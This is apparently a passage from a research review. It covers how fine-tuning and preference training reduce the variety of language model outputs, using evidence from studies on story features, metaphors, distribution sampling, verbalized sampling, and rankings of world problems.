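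Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, provide evidence that fine-tuning can make a model's writing less varied. They had base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families write stories, then measured how much features such as location, genre and the main character's name varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller base models, but instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied stories as they got larger. In models the researchers fine-tuned themselves, variety fell as the fit to the training examples improved, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

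Springer and colleagues then pretrained models with a short description of the topic and other features before each document. Fine-tuning taught the models to write a response that matched a description, but didn't adjust which descriptions they produced. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a standard tuned model and its base model on the story test. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore teaches a model how to respond but also narrows what it writes about. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning can also make answers more varied, depending on the model and the data.

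### Teaching a format without teaching the answer

Fortier and colleagues tested the opposite explanation, that fine-tuning reveals favorites the model already had, by controlling the training examples. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general instructions and 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images the model might favor for them.

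The model still favored certain images when it wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. Time was most often a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. The preference for one image was weaker for hope. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of its metaphors.

The researchers then repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each topic:

- When the extra metaphor used the model's favorite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic, with an average of 69%.
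- When it used the sixth most common image, such as time as a thief, that image appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers.
- When it used an implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich, the food never appeared. The favorite image still appeared in 32% of answers on average.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their own follow-up contradicts the second half of that claim, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Training also made 14 passes through the data, so the model saw even a single example 14 times. The experiment shows only that new ideas need more repetition than familiar ones. Five copies made up only about 0.5% of the training examples, and a company's data could easily contain that share of examples on one theme.

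Naming malaria as a major problem is less strange than calling time a sandwich, and may be more like using the sixth most common image for time, which a model can already produce but rarely does. If so, one post-training example that named malaria would do little to get it onto the model's short lists.

### Favorites in base models

Base models can also each converge on one answer, depending on the prompt. When Fortier and colleagues asked three base models to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the answers varied. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, Llama 3.1 8B answered "a river" 87% of the time, while OLMo 3 7B answered "a thief" 85% of the time and Qwen3 8B did so 76% of the time.

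These favorites existed before post-training, but the prompts helped bring them out. In another test, the researchers showed Llama three example metaphors before asking for one about time. It chose a river or a thief 99% of the time when the examples were well known, but only 29% of the time when they were less conventional. The base model was partly matching the style of the examples. The assistant-like opening may work similarly, because pretraining text can include answers written by earlier assistants.

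The favorites can also change during training. With the assistant-like opening, the Llama base model most often called language a bridge before the format-only fine-tuning and a map after it. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model may have several favorites and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones. For world problems, a base model might produce one typical list when writing like a charity report and another when writing like a newspaper. Post-training could then determine which list becomes the assistant's default.

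The two explanations are therefore compatible. The typicality formula assumes that the base model already assigns some answers higher probabilities than others, and that preference training only widens the gaps. The evidence fits this account: pretraining supplies the candidate answers, and post-training helps determine how often the model gives each one.

### The default answer may not be the most discussed one

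Fortier and colleagues report that, in a preliminary analysis, how often an answer appeared in the pretraining text could not by itself predict which answers models converged on. They give no figures and say they did not directly analyze the pretraining text, so this is only a hint.

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) gives a more detailed example. Current models often write stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, although the name is uncommon in literature and on the web. Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, about 3,053 contained at least one of 11 unusual words typical of the lighthouse stories. Those 3,053 were less than 4% of the stories and less than one in a million of all the model's training documents, yet they strongly influenced the stories it wrote.

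A model that always names climate change first may therefore not be naming the problem mentioned most often in its training data. The examples used in post-training, or the kinds of text that resemble an assistant's answer, could matter more than the total number of mentions. But these tests looked at metaphors and character names, which are matters of style. Facts and arguments about the size of a problem may influence a list of world problems in ways the tests don't capture.

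### Sampling answers and describing them

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested variety on tasks with known targets. In one, the model had to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time over 200 separate calls. They measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and actual shares. A model that always answered A would have an error of (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3.

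| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

These are averages over five targets. The base models saw example questions and answers, while the tuned models received ordinary chat prompts, which could explain some of the difference. Jang and colleagues ran a second test that used the same prompt for every model. They started with Qwen's base model and added the changes from instruction tuning a quarter at a time. The error rose steadily from 0.20 to 0.46, so the prompts can't be the main cause.

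In OLMo-2, the error grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning and DPO increased it by about the same amount. Further pretraining, mostly on code, did not increase the error in Qwen. Mistral's developer says it post-trained the model with supervised fine-tuning and without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so raters' preferences probably don't explain the whole effect.

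Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to describe the target distribution in a single answer instead of sampling from it, and the error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. This test was easy because the prompt stated the target and the model only had to repeat it. In a harder test with 100 Pew survey questions, the error against the real survey results was 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as 100 different invented people and 0.22 when it estimated the percentages directly. The direct estimates were more accurate than the simulated answers even on the 25 questions where the direct estimates were worst.

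### Asking for the most important problem 200 times

Jang and colleagues also asked four instruction-tuned models for the most important problem and the top policy priority. They used either one fixed prompt or ten paraphrases chosen at random, with 200 calls each time. They measured the variety of answers by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of calls that gave a particular answer. The table gives e^entropy, the equivalent number of equally common answers.

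| Model | Problem, fixed prompt | Problem, paraphrases | Priority, fixed prompt | Priority, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 123 | 100 | 60 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.5 | 19 | 8 | 63 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 15 | 5 | 32 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 8 | 22 | 15 | 46 |

Paraphrasing increased variety in seven of the eight cases. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect on average across all the open-ended questions in the study.

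The table counts different wordings of the same problem separately. The researchers ignored differences in capital letters, punctuation and articles, but "climate change" and "the climate crisis" would still count as two answers. This probably explains much of Llama's apparent variety.

The gain from paraphrasing could also come from ten separate default answers. If a model always gave the same answer to a given paraphrase, but a different answer to each of the ten, the table would show 10. Pooling would then combine answers to ten slightly different questions. The experiment included no base models, so it doesn't show whether post-training narrowed the answers to these two questions.

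### Two rankings from one model

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt called verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. When asked to name a US state 100 times, Claude 4 Sonnet answered California 95 times and named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, it named 20 different states in 100 answers, and California came up five times.

Most of this gain comes from asking for many answers at once. Across 40 such questions, separate requests covered 10% of the valid answers on average, plain lists covered 64% and lists with probabilities covered 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

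Probabilities help rank a model's answers, because a plain list of all 50 states names each one only once. In a small test reported in *Verbalized Sampling*, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the states that roughly matched how often each state appeared in a collection of 900 million web documents. Repeated single answers matched those frequencies much less closely. If the same happened with world problems, asking for a list with probabilities would bring up more problems but might rank them by how much people discuss them.

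The next example uses invented figures to show how the two methods could disagree. The model gives the same list of three problems every time. S is the salience index, which combines repeated lists into a ranking. The remaining 10% of the described distribution goes to other problems.

| Problem | Place on every sampled list | S | Described share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | First | 1 | 30% |
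| Inequality | Second | 0.67 | 15% |
| War | Third | 0.33 | 25% |
| Disease | Absent | 0 | 20% |

The lists rank inequality second, but the description ranks it last of the four. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.4.

Sampled lists are a better guide than described distributions to what users will read. The meaning of a described distribution depends on the prompt. A model asked "What percentage of people would name each problem?" is being asked to forecast public opinion, while one asked "What is the probability that each is the most important problem?" is being asked for its own judgment. A request for answers "with their probabilities" could mean either, so researchers should specify which they want.

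### Less variety is not more salience

Similarity scores and entropy measure how much a model's answers vary, but they can't show whether the answers are ranked by magnitude or by salience. A model that always answers "heart disease, cancer, accidents" when asked for the biggest causes of death in the United States shows no variety, but its order is correct. A model could also give varied answers by naming a different disaster from the news each time, and its ranking would then follow salience.

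The typicality formula shows why the two can change separately. Suppose the log of the base model's probability of naming a problem is

a + b × log(magnitude) + c × log(mentions)

If raters consider all the answers equally good, preference training multiplies both b and c by γ. The answers become narrower, but the ratio c / b stays the same, as it does whenever a model only becomes more certain. If raters also reward answers that name larger problems, b might rise further, and salience would have less influence relative to magnitude even though the list was narrower. If they reward answers that name problems in the news, c would rise instead.

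Narrow writing doesn't have to mean changed judgments either, as the story experiment by Nik Khah and Bahreini suggested.

To measure the ratio, a researcher could have a base model and its tuned version continue "The world's most important problem is" and record the probability of each problem's name, adding up common alternatives such as "climate change" and "global warming". The logs of those totals could serve as the scores in the regression. Probabilities would work better than counts of how often each model names a problem, because a model that gives few different answers would leave most problems with a count of zero. Repeating the test with several openings would show whether the ratio depends on the kind of text the model is continuing.
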